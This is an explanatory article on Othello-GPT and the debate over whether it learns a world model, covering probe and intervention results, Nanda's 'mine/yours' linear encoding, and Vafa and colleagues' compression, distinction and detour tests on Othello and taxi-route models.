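# Keyon Vafa's Othello results and the debate over Othello-GPT's world model

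## Othello-GPT and what probes found in it

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Kenneth Li, then at Harvard, and his co-authors trained it on transcripts of the board game Othello, and its only task was to predict the next move from the moves so far. The transcripts contained no picture of the board and no rules. Researchers have since used Othello-GPT as a test case for whether learning to predict sequences gives a network a world model, meaning some grasp of the states and rules that generate its data, or only a long list of correlations.

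In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported that they could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and that editing this activity changed the predicted moves to match. Neel Nanda and others then found a simpler way to do both. Keyon Vafa and co-authors later tested two versions of the network from Li's original experiment by the move sequences they accept. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), summarizing that work in *From States to Dynamics*, write that the version trained on random games treated identical boards as identical, but the version trained on championship games did not.

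### From a board to a list of squares

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one straight row of enemy discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc then flips. A player must pass if they have no such move, and may not pass otherwise. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

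Discs never leave their squares, but they can change colour repeatedly. In the federation's sample opening, Black plays C4 and flips the white disc on D4. White replies with C3 and flips D4 back. A transcript of this opening reads "C4, C3". It doesn't mention D4, although the disc there has changed colour twice and Black's next legal moves depend on its colour.

The four centre squares start out full, so a game has at most 60 moves, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one per playable square, is enough to record any game. Each token is only an index, so nothing in the data marks C4 as a neighbour of C5. Passes aren't recorded either, so the same colour can move twice in a row without the sequence marking it.

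### The model and its two training sets

Othello-GPT has eight layers. It keeps a list of 512 numbers, called activations, for each move in the sequence, and each layer updates the list using information from that move and earlier ones. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into a probability for each of the 60 squares where the next move could be played. Li and colleagues started with random weights and adjusted them to make the actual next move more probable.

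Othello-GPT refers to two networks with the same architecture, trained on different sets of games. The championship model was trained on 80% of about 140,500 games between strong human players, which came from two online archives of 7,605 and 132,921 games. The synthetic model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, nearly 180 times as many as the championship model. Most later work on "Othello-GPT" concerns only the synthetic model, though this is easy to miss.

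The simplest check on either network is whether its top prediction is a legal move when it is given a partial game it has not seen. Li and colleagues found an error rate of 0.01% for the synthetic model and 5.17% for the championship model, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network of the same design. The championship model's rate amounts to about three illegal predictions in a full-length game. A very simple network can reach a similar rate on random games. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a series of smaller networks on such games, and one with a single layer and a single attention head (the component that draws information from earlier moves) predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

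Top predictions also don't show all of the synthetic model's uncertainty. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves and found that the total grows during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that 99.94% of its top moves were legal overall, but 98.67% were legal directly after a pass.

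The tree of possible games is far too large for the synthetic model to have memorized whole, and Li and colleagues also tested directly for memorization. Black has four possible first moves. They generated 20 million random games that left out one of the four, and with it a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on them. The error rate rose only to 0.02% on test sequences absent from its training data. This rules out recall of whole sequences, but some test boards will still have occurred in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the network only ever receives moves. They did not run this test on the championship model.

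### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They run many games through Othello-GPT, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activations after each move. They then train the probe to predict the state of a given square from those activations, and test it on positions it wasn't trained on. If it does well, the activations contain information about that square in a form the probe can extract.

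How much a probe's success establishes depends on how powerful the probe is. A large enough classifier could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board by itself, so its success would provide little evidence about Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues therefore used two weak kinds of probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe adds one hidden layer between the activations and the answer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. For comparison, they also trained the same kinds of probe on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some trace of the moves.

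Each probe classified a board square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives Li and colleagues' error rates at the best layer of each network.

| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes do barely better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and their error rate never falls below 20%. Nonlinear probes do far better than linear ones on the trained network but only slightly better on the untrained one, so their extra capacity cannot by itself explain the result. Something in the trained activations makes the board easier to recover.

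Judged by probe accuracy, the measure first used to argue that Othello-GPT has a world model, the championship model's world model was markedly poorer than the synthetic model's. The probe error was 9.4% for the championship model, or about six wrong squares per board, and 1.7% for the synthetic model, or about one. The synthetic model's board also becomes more readable up to the seventh layer, whereas the championship model's readability peaks at the fourth and then declines.

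### Editing the board

Even if a probe can read the board from the model's activations, the model might not use that information to choose its next move. Li illustrated this with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow outside a window hears two people call out Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves of its own. Someone then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position, which corresponds to what the probe finds. To learn whether the crow relies on the seeds, one has to rearrange them and listen to what it calls next.

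The corresponding experiment on a network is an intervention. Li and colleagues took a partial game and chose one square to alter, for instance by turning a white disc black. At a chosen layer they adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. In symbols, each step replaces the activations $x$ by

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

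where $B'$ is the altered board, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is the procedure that normally trains a probe, turned around: the probe stays fixed and the activations move.

Editing a single layer is not enough, because the next layer again draws on earlier moves, whose activations still reflect the original game, and partly restores the old board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every later layer. The starting layer also mattered, because the network has not yet formed a reliable representation of the board in the earliest layers, and too little computation remains in the last ones for a change to affect the output.

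Finally, they compared the edited network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as mistakes. Over 1,000 cases with boards that can occur in play, the edited network averaged 0.12 mistakes. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes when compared with the same altered boards.

A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce, such as boards with two separate clusters of discs. Predictions averaged 0.06 mistakes with the edit, against 2.59 without it. These cases are more informative than the first set because no legal move sequence leads to such boards. If the activations held only a summary of the move sequence, which the probe had learned to translate into a board, the edited activations would have no sequence to summarize, and sensible predictions would be hard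 to explain.

These averages describe the synthetic model. Li and colleagues do not name the network next to the numbers, but their worked example of an edit and their discussion of how to score the experiment both use the synthetic model. Nanda's later work, which used only that model, lists the same 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method. For the championship model, Li and colleagues published maps that show how much each square's colour affects a predicted move. In the synthetic model, the squares that matter are almost exactly those that make the move legal, while in the championship model many others matter too, which Li and colleagues attribute to expert strategy. The maps show that edits to the championship model's activations affect its predictions, but they include no error count to compare with 0.12.

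### "Mine" and "yours"

A common view in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, is that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, so a weighted sum should be enough to read it. The failure of linear probes suggested that Othello-GPT stored its board in some other form, which would be a counterexample to this view. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2023 post on what he describes as about 20 hours of work, Nanda found that the probes had been trained to read the wrong feature.

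Nanda's clue was that some single neurons in the synthetic model fired on every other move. One responded when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colours were reversed on even-numbered moves. This pattern makes much more sense if the neuron tracks whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent than if it tracks the disc's colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules of Othello are the same for each with the colours swapped. Nanda trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves, and each was nearly perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other half of the moves once he reversed its answers.

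The relative encoding labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player to move, as the sample opening illustrates. After C4, it is White's turn and D4 is black, so D4 is labeled "yours". After C3, it is Black's turn and D4 has flipped to white, so its label is still "yours". The disc on D5 stays black throughout, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine".

This is why a linear probe for absolute colour had to fail. Let $r = +1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it does not, and let $t = +1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The disc is black exactly when $r$ and $t$ have the same sign. If the activations represent $r$ and $t$ as two separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a score $ar + bt + c$. The scores for the two black cases add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for the two white cases, so no choice of weights can make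 both black scores positive and both white scores negative. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two features, and Nanda guessed that Li's nonlinear probes had done this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the finding systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. On the synthetic model, a linear probe for black, white or empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy at any layer. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% their nonlinear probe reached for absolute colour. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network on random games and got similar accuracies of 75.8% and 99.5%, so the result is not specific to one training run.

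Editing became simpler as well. In place of repeated small steps guided by a nonlinear probe, Nanda and colleagues added one vector at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Over 1,000 cases, flipping a disc this way left 0.10 mistakes on average, against 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried, left 0.02 against 2.73. The gain in simplicity matters more than the small gain in accuracy. A long optimization could push a network into some odd state that happens to give the right output, and there is much less room for that in a single addition. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, have since found that such vectors can be summed to alter several squares at once, still with almost no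 mistakes.

Nanda and colleagues also traced some of the computation. A transformer with eight layers cannot take 60 steps in a row, so it cannot update the board move by move as a programmer would. In the synthetic model, a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy after only the first layer's attention heads have acted. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits an encoding of discs as "mine" and "yours". The activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped.

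Two findings limit what can be concluded from these results. First, from about move 30 onward, the synthetic model often identifies the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has shortcuts for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal anyway, although edits to its internal board still work there, with 0.112 mistakes on average. Second, Hazineh and colleagues trained one-layer networks in which a linear probe can also read the board, but editing that board does not steer the predicted move, so a probe can find a board that the network does not use.

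### What the moves alone give away

These accuracies have no obvious baseline. Guessing "empty" is one option and an untrained network is another, but a network could beat both by recording who played where, without computing any flips. In October 2026, Garg measured how well such a record predicts the board. For each square, he noted whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. He then trained classifiers on this record alone, with no access to Othello-GPT, to predict the true state of each square in random games.

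The best classifier on the record labeled 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, while Garg's linear probe on the synthetic model's activations got 74.5%. Even a linear classifier on the record reached 76%, so the comparison does not depend on using a more powerful classifier for the record. Li's linear probes on the same network had scored about the same, at 79.6%. These scores are possible even if the network computed no flips.

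When each square is classified as mine, yours or empty, the move record alone gives 81% accuracy, and the linear probe on the activations gives 98.6%. Since the moves fully determine the board, a perfect reader would score 100%, so the probe closes 92% of the gap between 81% and 100%. That gap is due to flipped discs, so the activations of the model trained on synthetic games contain the results of flips in a form that a weighted sum can read.

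Garg's nonlinear probe for absolute colour falls in between, at 89.2%, or 45% of the distance. This is well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues reported, but Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than they did, and treats his scores as lower bounds. Li's figure would cover about nine-tenths of the distance from the same 80% baseline. The championship model's best score, 90.6%, can't be compared this way because Garg computed his baseline only for random games, and placements alone may reveal more or less of the board in expert games.

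## Vafa's sequence tests and their results on Othello

Probes and interventions both need access to Othello-GPT's activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the same two networks using only their outputs. They compared the sequences of moves each network accepts after a given history with the sequences that the rules allow.

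### The world as a finite automaton

The framework treats the world as a finite automaton, a finite set of states with fixed rules for how each token changes the state. In Othello, each token is a move, and a state consists of the board position and the player to move. A legal move leads to another such state, while an illegal move leads to a "reject" state that no later move can leave.

A network like Othello-GPT gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers need a cut-off to decide which moves it accepts. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above an acceptance threshold, ε, which they set at 0.01 for Othello. The model accepts a longer continuation if it accepts each move in turn. Let $L^m(s)$ be all the continuations that the model accepts after the moves $s$, and let $L^W(q)$ be all those that are legal from state $q$. The model recovers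 the world if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$$

for every legal sequence $s$, where $q(s)$ is the state that $s$ leads to. This definition concerns only behaviour. A network could meet it without storing the board in any form a probe can find, and a network with a perfectly readable board would fail if its predictions ignored that board.

In principle, checking one move at a time is enough to establish that a model has recovered the world. A continuation is legal when each of its moves is legal after the ones before it, so the model only has to accept exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. The legal-move test resembles this check but examines only the top predicted move, not the other moves the model accepts or rejects. A model can also score near 100% on the test while being far from recovering the world.

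Vafa and colleagues use a simplified game, cumulative Connect-4, to show that a model can score well on the legal-move test with no information about the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone has lined up four. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7 after any history. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%. Every move is legal on those boards, so the model scores over 99% on the test.

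The Connect-4 example shows that the legal-move test can't measure how much of the board a model has kept track of, because many different boards may allow the same next move. It doesn't show that Othello-GPT's legal moves are lucky guesses, since guessing is much less likely to work in Othello, where an untrained network almost always predicts an illegal move.

### Telling boards apart

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. This separating continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, the shortest one has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves do not separate the boards.

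Othello has an example right at the start. Black can open with D3 or C4, among other moves. These lead to different boards, but White has the same three legal replies on both: C3, C5 and E3. A test of the next move alone cannot separate them. The two-move continuation C3, C4 can, because it is legal after D3, while after C4 the square C4 is already full. (Late in a game, two different boards can have exactly the same legal continuations, and the theorem then treats them as one state.)

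The shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another form what the paper calls the Myhill–Nerode boundary between them. "Shortest" here means that every earlier part of the continuation is legal from both states. Write $B_{\text{true}}$ for this boundary, and $D_{\text{true}}$ for all continuations, short or long, that are legal from the first state but not from the second. The model's counterparts, $B_{\text{model}}$ and $D_{\text{model}}$, are defined in the same way from the continuations that it accepts after a history leading to each state. Two scores compare them:

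$$\text{distinction recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}}\cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|},$$

$$\text{distinction precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}}\cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}.$$

Recall is the share of the real differences between two boards that show up in the model's behaviour. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real. The uniform guesser in Connect-4 accepts every move after every history, so its recall is 0 for every pair of boards.

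### Recognizing the same board

A model should also behave the same way after two histories that lead to the same board. The move orders D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 are an example. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black on D5 and E4. In both orders, Black's first move flips D4 to black, White's C3 flips it back, and Black's second move flips it to black again. White ends up on C3 and E5, and Black on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4.

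White now has only two legal moves, C5 and E3. A model that has recovered the rules accepts only these two after either order, and accepts the same continuations after both orders for the rest of the game. Compression precision measures how often the continuations accepted after two such orders match. Because both orders lead to the same board, any difference in the model's behaviour is an error, and each pair of orders scores either 1 or 0.

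Compression precision checks whether a model's predictions are consistent, but not whether the moves it accepts are legal. A model would fail if it gave C5 a probability of 0.3 after one order and 0.005 after the other, but not for wrongly accepting A1 after both. The uniform guesser would even get a perfect score, because it treats all histories alike. Compression and distinction have to be used together because a model can pass one of the tests by ignoring the board, but not both.

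### The results for the two networks

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used the trained networks that Li and colleagues had released. They simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two different games had reached, so they had two move orders for each board. The synthetic model, unlike the championship model, was also trained on random games.

After one of the two orders, they sampled 30 continuations from the model, each running to the end of the game and using only moves above the threshold. They then checked whether every move was also above the threshold after the other order. A single mismatch gave the pair a score of 0. In the three-move example above, a continuation can have up to 57 moves, so as many as 1,710 moves across the 30 continuations have to pass. More sampling could only uncover more mismatches, so the scores are upper bounds.

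To test distinction, Vafa and his colleagues paired different boards reached after the same number of moves, and again approximated each boundary with 30 sampled continuations. They ran each test on 1,000 samples.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
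| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model scores nearly perfectly on all three. Its compression result is especially strong because the test is so strict. For 98% of the pairs, 30 complete continuations produced no mismatch.

The championship model's compression precision rounds to zero, the same as an untrained network's. For practically every board, the researchers found some continuation that the model accepted after one move order and rejected after the other. One such mismatch is enough to fail a board, so the score doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour differed between the two orders. The distinction scores are more informative. About two thirds of the differences in the model's behaviour between boards match real differences, compared with 2% for the untrained network. The model has clearly learned something about which moves go with which boards, but it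 picks up only about a quarter of the real differences.

Vafa and colleagues write that the older tests missed this contrast and showed the two networks performing similarly. Li and colleagues' figures don't quite support that, since the championship model had already done much worse than the synthetic one on both tests. The sequence tests showed how large the gap was and revealed a kind of failure that neither the legal-move rate nor the probe score measures.

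### Forcing the model off its path

Mismatched continuations might have no practical consequences, so the researchers also ran a detour test. The model plays out a game, but each move it chooses has a fixed chance of being replaced by another legal move. A "random" detour is any legal move, and an "adversarial" detour is the legal move the model ranks lowest. The test counts the games in which the model never proposes an illegal move.

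| Games that stay legal, by chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship model, random detours | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship model, adversarial detours | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Synthetic model, random detours | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Synthetic model, adversarial detours | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

The reported standard errors correspond to about 100 games per entry, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between the networks is far larger. Even the championship model's 66% at the lowest detour rate overstates how well it handles detours, because with a 1% chance at each of 60 moves, about 55% of games contain no detour. If those games all stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with at least one detour did.

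The championship model scores 100% without detours, although hardly any full game would stay legal at its 5% error rate on unseen human games. In its own games, every earlier move was its own top choice, which keeps it in familiar positions. In the taxi version of this test, described below, the model always follows its top prediction. If the Othello version did the same and started from the normal opening position, each network could play only one game without detours, and the 100% describes that single game.

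The synthetic model's near-perfect results also depend on how its moves are chosen. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the model's predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout. The small probabilities it gives to illegal moves add up over a whole game. Vafa and colleagues write that the model "recovers the true world model", which is a fair description at a threshold of 0.01 but not exact.

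Detours are also not the hardest possible test. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had various opponents try to provoke illegal moves from them. An opponent that always played the legal move the model considered least likely did about as well as one that played at random. Random and least-likely detours also have similar effects in Othello. A third opponent looked one step ahead for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 52% for the least-likely-move opponent. The synthetic Othello model's detour results are good evidence that it can handle unusual positions, but weaker evidence of how it handles the positions that are hardest for it.

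### The same tests on taxi routes

Most of the paper by Vafa and colleagues is about Manhattan. They turned records of taxi rides into sequences that give a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations with at least 91% accuracy.

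| Taxi model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

As in Othello, the model trained on random sequences did best. When detours replaced half of each model's choices with random legal turns, the random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes, while the shortest-route model completed none. The random-walk model had about 30 times as many training sequences as the shortest-route model and many more parameters, so randomness is not the only difference between them. But the model trained with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk model and scored no better than the shortest-route model.

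Training on random games does not always work better than training on human games. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, a random opponent led the model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move 67% of the time, but a model trained on 16 million human games only 11% of the time. The human-game model's advantage shrank when play began from unfamiliar positions, with its failure rate rising to 50% after 60 random opening moves.

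Unlike the synthetic Othello model, the random-walk taxi model had a serious problem with compression. It told different states apart almost perfectly, but for half of them it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same state. Its compression precision was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the mismatches appeared in later turns.

Later work on taxi models suggests a possible explanation for such a mismatch. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that kept pairs of routes to a shared intersection fixed and moved the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the correct intersection could still be decoded after both routes in 99.8% of conditions. The model represented the shared intersection correctly but made errors about its position later in the ride. A low compression score can therefore come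 from errors that build up along the continuation, as well as from a failure to represent the shared state at the start. The championship model's score of 0.00 could have come from either. Training also affects compression on taxi routes. A model in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reached 0.71 with a different training objective.

Vafa and colleagues made the taxi failures visible by reconstructing the street map that each model's routes implied. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the models' maps. They also tested large language models on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was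 only 0.21.

The paper's abstract says that "in all domains" the metrics show the models' world models to be "far less coherent than they appear", which is true of the taxi models, the language models and the championship model, but not of the synthetic Othello model. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported more precisely that one of the two Othello networks had formed a coherent world model and none of the taxi models had. The exception matters for Othello-GPT because Nanda and others found the linear board in the synthetic model.

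## Why the model trained on championship games fails

The championship model's top prediction is legal about 95% of the time, yet its compression precision is zero and it rarely completes a legal game after a few detours. This failure could have more than one cause. The tests may magnify small errors, the model may have learned which moves are good instead of which are legal, the test positions may be unlike anything in human games, or the training set may have been too small.

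### How large the failure is

Because a single mismatch fails a pair of move orders, even rare mismatches can produce a compression score of zero. Suppose that 0.5% of its decisions to accept or reject a move differ between the orders, each independently of the rest. For a board halfway through a game, 30 continuations of 30 moves give 900 chances of a mismatch, so the pair passes with probability

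$$0.995^{900} \approx 0.011.$$

A model whose decisions agree 99.5% of the time would therefore score about 0.01.

The actual test is even stricter, because most of its boards come from early in the game. Vafa and colleagues needed boards that at least two of their 1,000 random games had reached. Othello has about 390,000 possible sequences of eight moves, so few of those games can still share a board after the eighth move. From a board five moves into the game, 30 complete continuations contain about 1,650 moves. If mismatches are independent, any mismatch rate above about 0.3% per move gives a score that rounds to zero. The synthetic model's score of 0.98 corresponds to roughly one mismatch in 80,000 moves.

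Real mismatches are probably not independent. If rare, independent mismatches caused the failures, checking three times as many continuations would cube compression precision, the share of pairs that pass. For the shortest-route taxi model, going from 10 continuations to 30 lowered it from 0.14 to 0.10, while cubing would have lowered it to 0.003. Most of the failing pairs must have differed enough to fail within the first 10 continuations. Vafa and colleagues published no such check for Othello, so the championship model's score of zero could reflect either large differences or many small ones.

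They also varied the acceptance threshold only for the taxi models. (These runs have larger standard errors than the main test, and their scores at 0.01 differ slightly from it.)

| Taxi model and score | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, compression precision | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Random walks, compression precision | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
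| Random walks, distinction recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

With a lower threshold, a model accepts more moves after every history, which makes the compression test easier to pass. If the threshold is low enough, the model also accepts illegal moves, and distinction recall falls sharply. No threshold gave any taxi model good scores on every test, so the conclusion about those models does not depend on the choice of 0.01. The championship model's compression score of zero might well rise at a lower threshold, though its distinction recall would perhaps fall in a similar way.

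The detour results are less dramatic when compared with the model's ordinary error rate. If each of 60 predictions is legal with probability 0.95, the whole game stays legal with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. The championship model completed the same share of games when random detours replaced 10% of its moves, and did somewhat worse at higher detour rates, completing 1%. An error about once every 20 moves is enough to produce most of the effect, although Vafa and colleagues write that the model "fails immediately".

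By the same arithmetic, the two networks were already far apart on the legal-move test. Over 60 independent predictions, a legal-move rate of 94.83% implies a completely legal game 4% of the time, while a rate of 99.99% implies one 99% of the time. Of the older measures, only the linear probe that classifies each square as black, white or empty gave the two networks similar scores.

### Good moves and legal moves

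Li and colleagues explain the championship model by what it had to predict: "Rather than learning rules, this Othello-GPT learns to make strategically good moves." The sentence is in the caption to their maps of which squares affect a predicted move, known as saliency maps. To make a map, they alter the internal board one square at a time, using the same kind of edit as in their interventions. The score of square $s$ is the resulting fall in the predicted move's probability:

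$$S_s = p_0 - p_s,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before the edit and $p_s$ the probability after it.

The high scores of squares that don't affect legality are consistent with the model having learned some strategy, but they could also result from imprecise edits. The edits depend on a probe that misreads about six squares per board in this network, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may change squares unintentionally. If the network's representations of neighbouring squares overlap, many squares would appear to matter even without any strategy. The paper also gives no measure of how good the model's moves are.

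Nanda remarked in his 2023 post that the model trained to play well "seems to have a much worse world model". He was commenting on existing results, since his own experiments used only the synthetic model. He estimated that the board takes up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, two for each square. He reasoned that this is worthwhile for a network whose only task is to predict legal moves, but that cruder rules of thumb would take up much less capacity and might work tolerably well.

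The training task also affects what a threshold of 1% measures. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so with ten legal moves, an ideal predictor gives each a probability of 10% and every illegal move zero. Experts avoid most legal moves. If they choose seven of the ten less than 1% of the time each, an ideal predictor of expert play gives each of those seven a probability below 1%. The test then counts those moves as rejected, even if the network represents the rules perfectly.

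Rejecting legal but bad moves lowers both distinction scores. Recall falls when only one of two boards allows a bad move, because the model rejects the move on both and misses the difference. Precision falls when a move is legal on both boards but good on only one, because the model accepts it on one board and rejects it on the other, which the test counts as a false difference. A perfect predictor of expert play would therefore score below 1 on both measures, and some unknown part of the championship model's shortfall comes from its task rather than from mistakes about the rules.

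Even an ideal predictor could fail the compression test on championship games, because human players vary in strength. Suppose two move orders reach the same board, but one contains a choice that a strong player would avoid. Weak moves are then more likely after that order, and an ideal predictor would adjust its probabilities. It might give some move 1.2% after one order and 0.8% after the other, and the pair would fail. In random games, the earlier moves give no information about the next move once the board is known. Strategy alone can't explain the compression failures, because the best move depends only on the board and whose turn it is.

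Even a small share of such moves can make a model fail the test. Suppose that every position has two legal moves with probabilities just above 1%, which together make up about 2% of the sampled moves, or 33 out of 1,650. If each has a one in ten chance of dropping below the threshold when the earlier moves are played in the other order, all 33 would stay above it in only about 3% of pairs, and only those pairs would pass. This mechanism is possible but hasn't been measured. It shows that a model could fail the compression test while representing both boards correctly.

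Experts never play illegal moves, so an illegal top prediction is a mistake whether the aim is to predict good moves or legal ones. The detour test checks only whether the model's predicted move is legal, so it doesn't penalize the model for giving legal moves probabilities below 1%. This simple test is therefore better evidence than the distinction scores that the championship model has not fully learned the rules.

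### Positions from random play

Both sequence tests start from positions in simulated random games, which resemble the synthetic model's training data more closely than the championship model's. This difference is smaller in the compression test, because most of its boards occur only a few moves into a game and the model generates the continuations itself. The distinction test can use boards from any stage of a random game.

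In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues tested the championship model, which Li and colleagues had trained on human games, on 1,000 sequences of random legal moves. Its top prediction was legal 95% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as on unseen human games. Unfamiliar positions therefore do not explain its overall rate of illegal predictions.

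The model's accuracy was below average in the middle of the game, for sequences of about 10 to 30 moves. After 15 random moves, its next prediction was legal only 88% of the time. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorized surface patterns in the opening, when there are few possibilities, and note that the number of legal moves shrinks again late in the game as the board fills. Li and colleagues reported only an average for human games, so it isn't clear whether the model's accuracy also drops in the middle of those games.

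The experiment mainly tested whether legal predictions are associated with a particular structure inside the network. In a transformer's last layer, attention weights determine how much the representation of each move draws on earlier moves. Rohekar and colleagues treated the moves as variables in a causal system, computed a covariance matrix from these weights, and tested which moves were independent of each other given the others. The remaining links form a graph showing which earlier moves influenced each later one. In one example, Black's second move is possible only because Black's first move flipped a certain disc, and the graph links Black's second move to the first but not to White's reply.

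They then scored how clearly the attention weights imply such a graph. The score is

$$R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}},$$

where $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values from tests that found independence, and $H_{\text{dep}}$ is the entropy of those from tests that found dependence. If there is a clear structure, the first group should be spread out and the second should bunch near zero, so $R$ is high.

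The championship model's legal predictions had higher average $R$ scores than its illegal ones at every sequence length tested, and the difference was statistically significant for lengths of 15 to 22 moves. With raw attention weights alone, the difference was significant only at length 20. Removing attention heads with high scores reduced the share of legal predictions more than removing heads with low scores.

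These results suggest that the championship model has learned some of the dependencies between moves that the rules create and still uses them in games no expert would play. They do not show that a missing graph causes illegal predictions, because difficult positions could produce both unclear attention patterns and illegal moves. The abstract's claim that when the model generates illegal moves "it also fails to capture a causal structure" is stronger than the evidence, which is a difference in averages over a limited range of lengths. The paper also lacks a comparison with the synthetic model, which would show whether that model's near-perfect legality comes with clearer graphs.

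### Too few games

The championship model trained on about 112,000 games, and the synthetic model trained on 20 million. With up to 60 moves per game, that is at most 6.7 million training moves for the championship model and 1.2 billion for the synthetic one. A transformer of this size has roughly 25 million weights, so the championship model had several weights for every move it trained on. Its errors could come from having too few examples as easily as from the kind of games it learned from, and comparing the two models can't separate these effects because the models differ in both respects.

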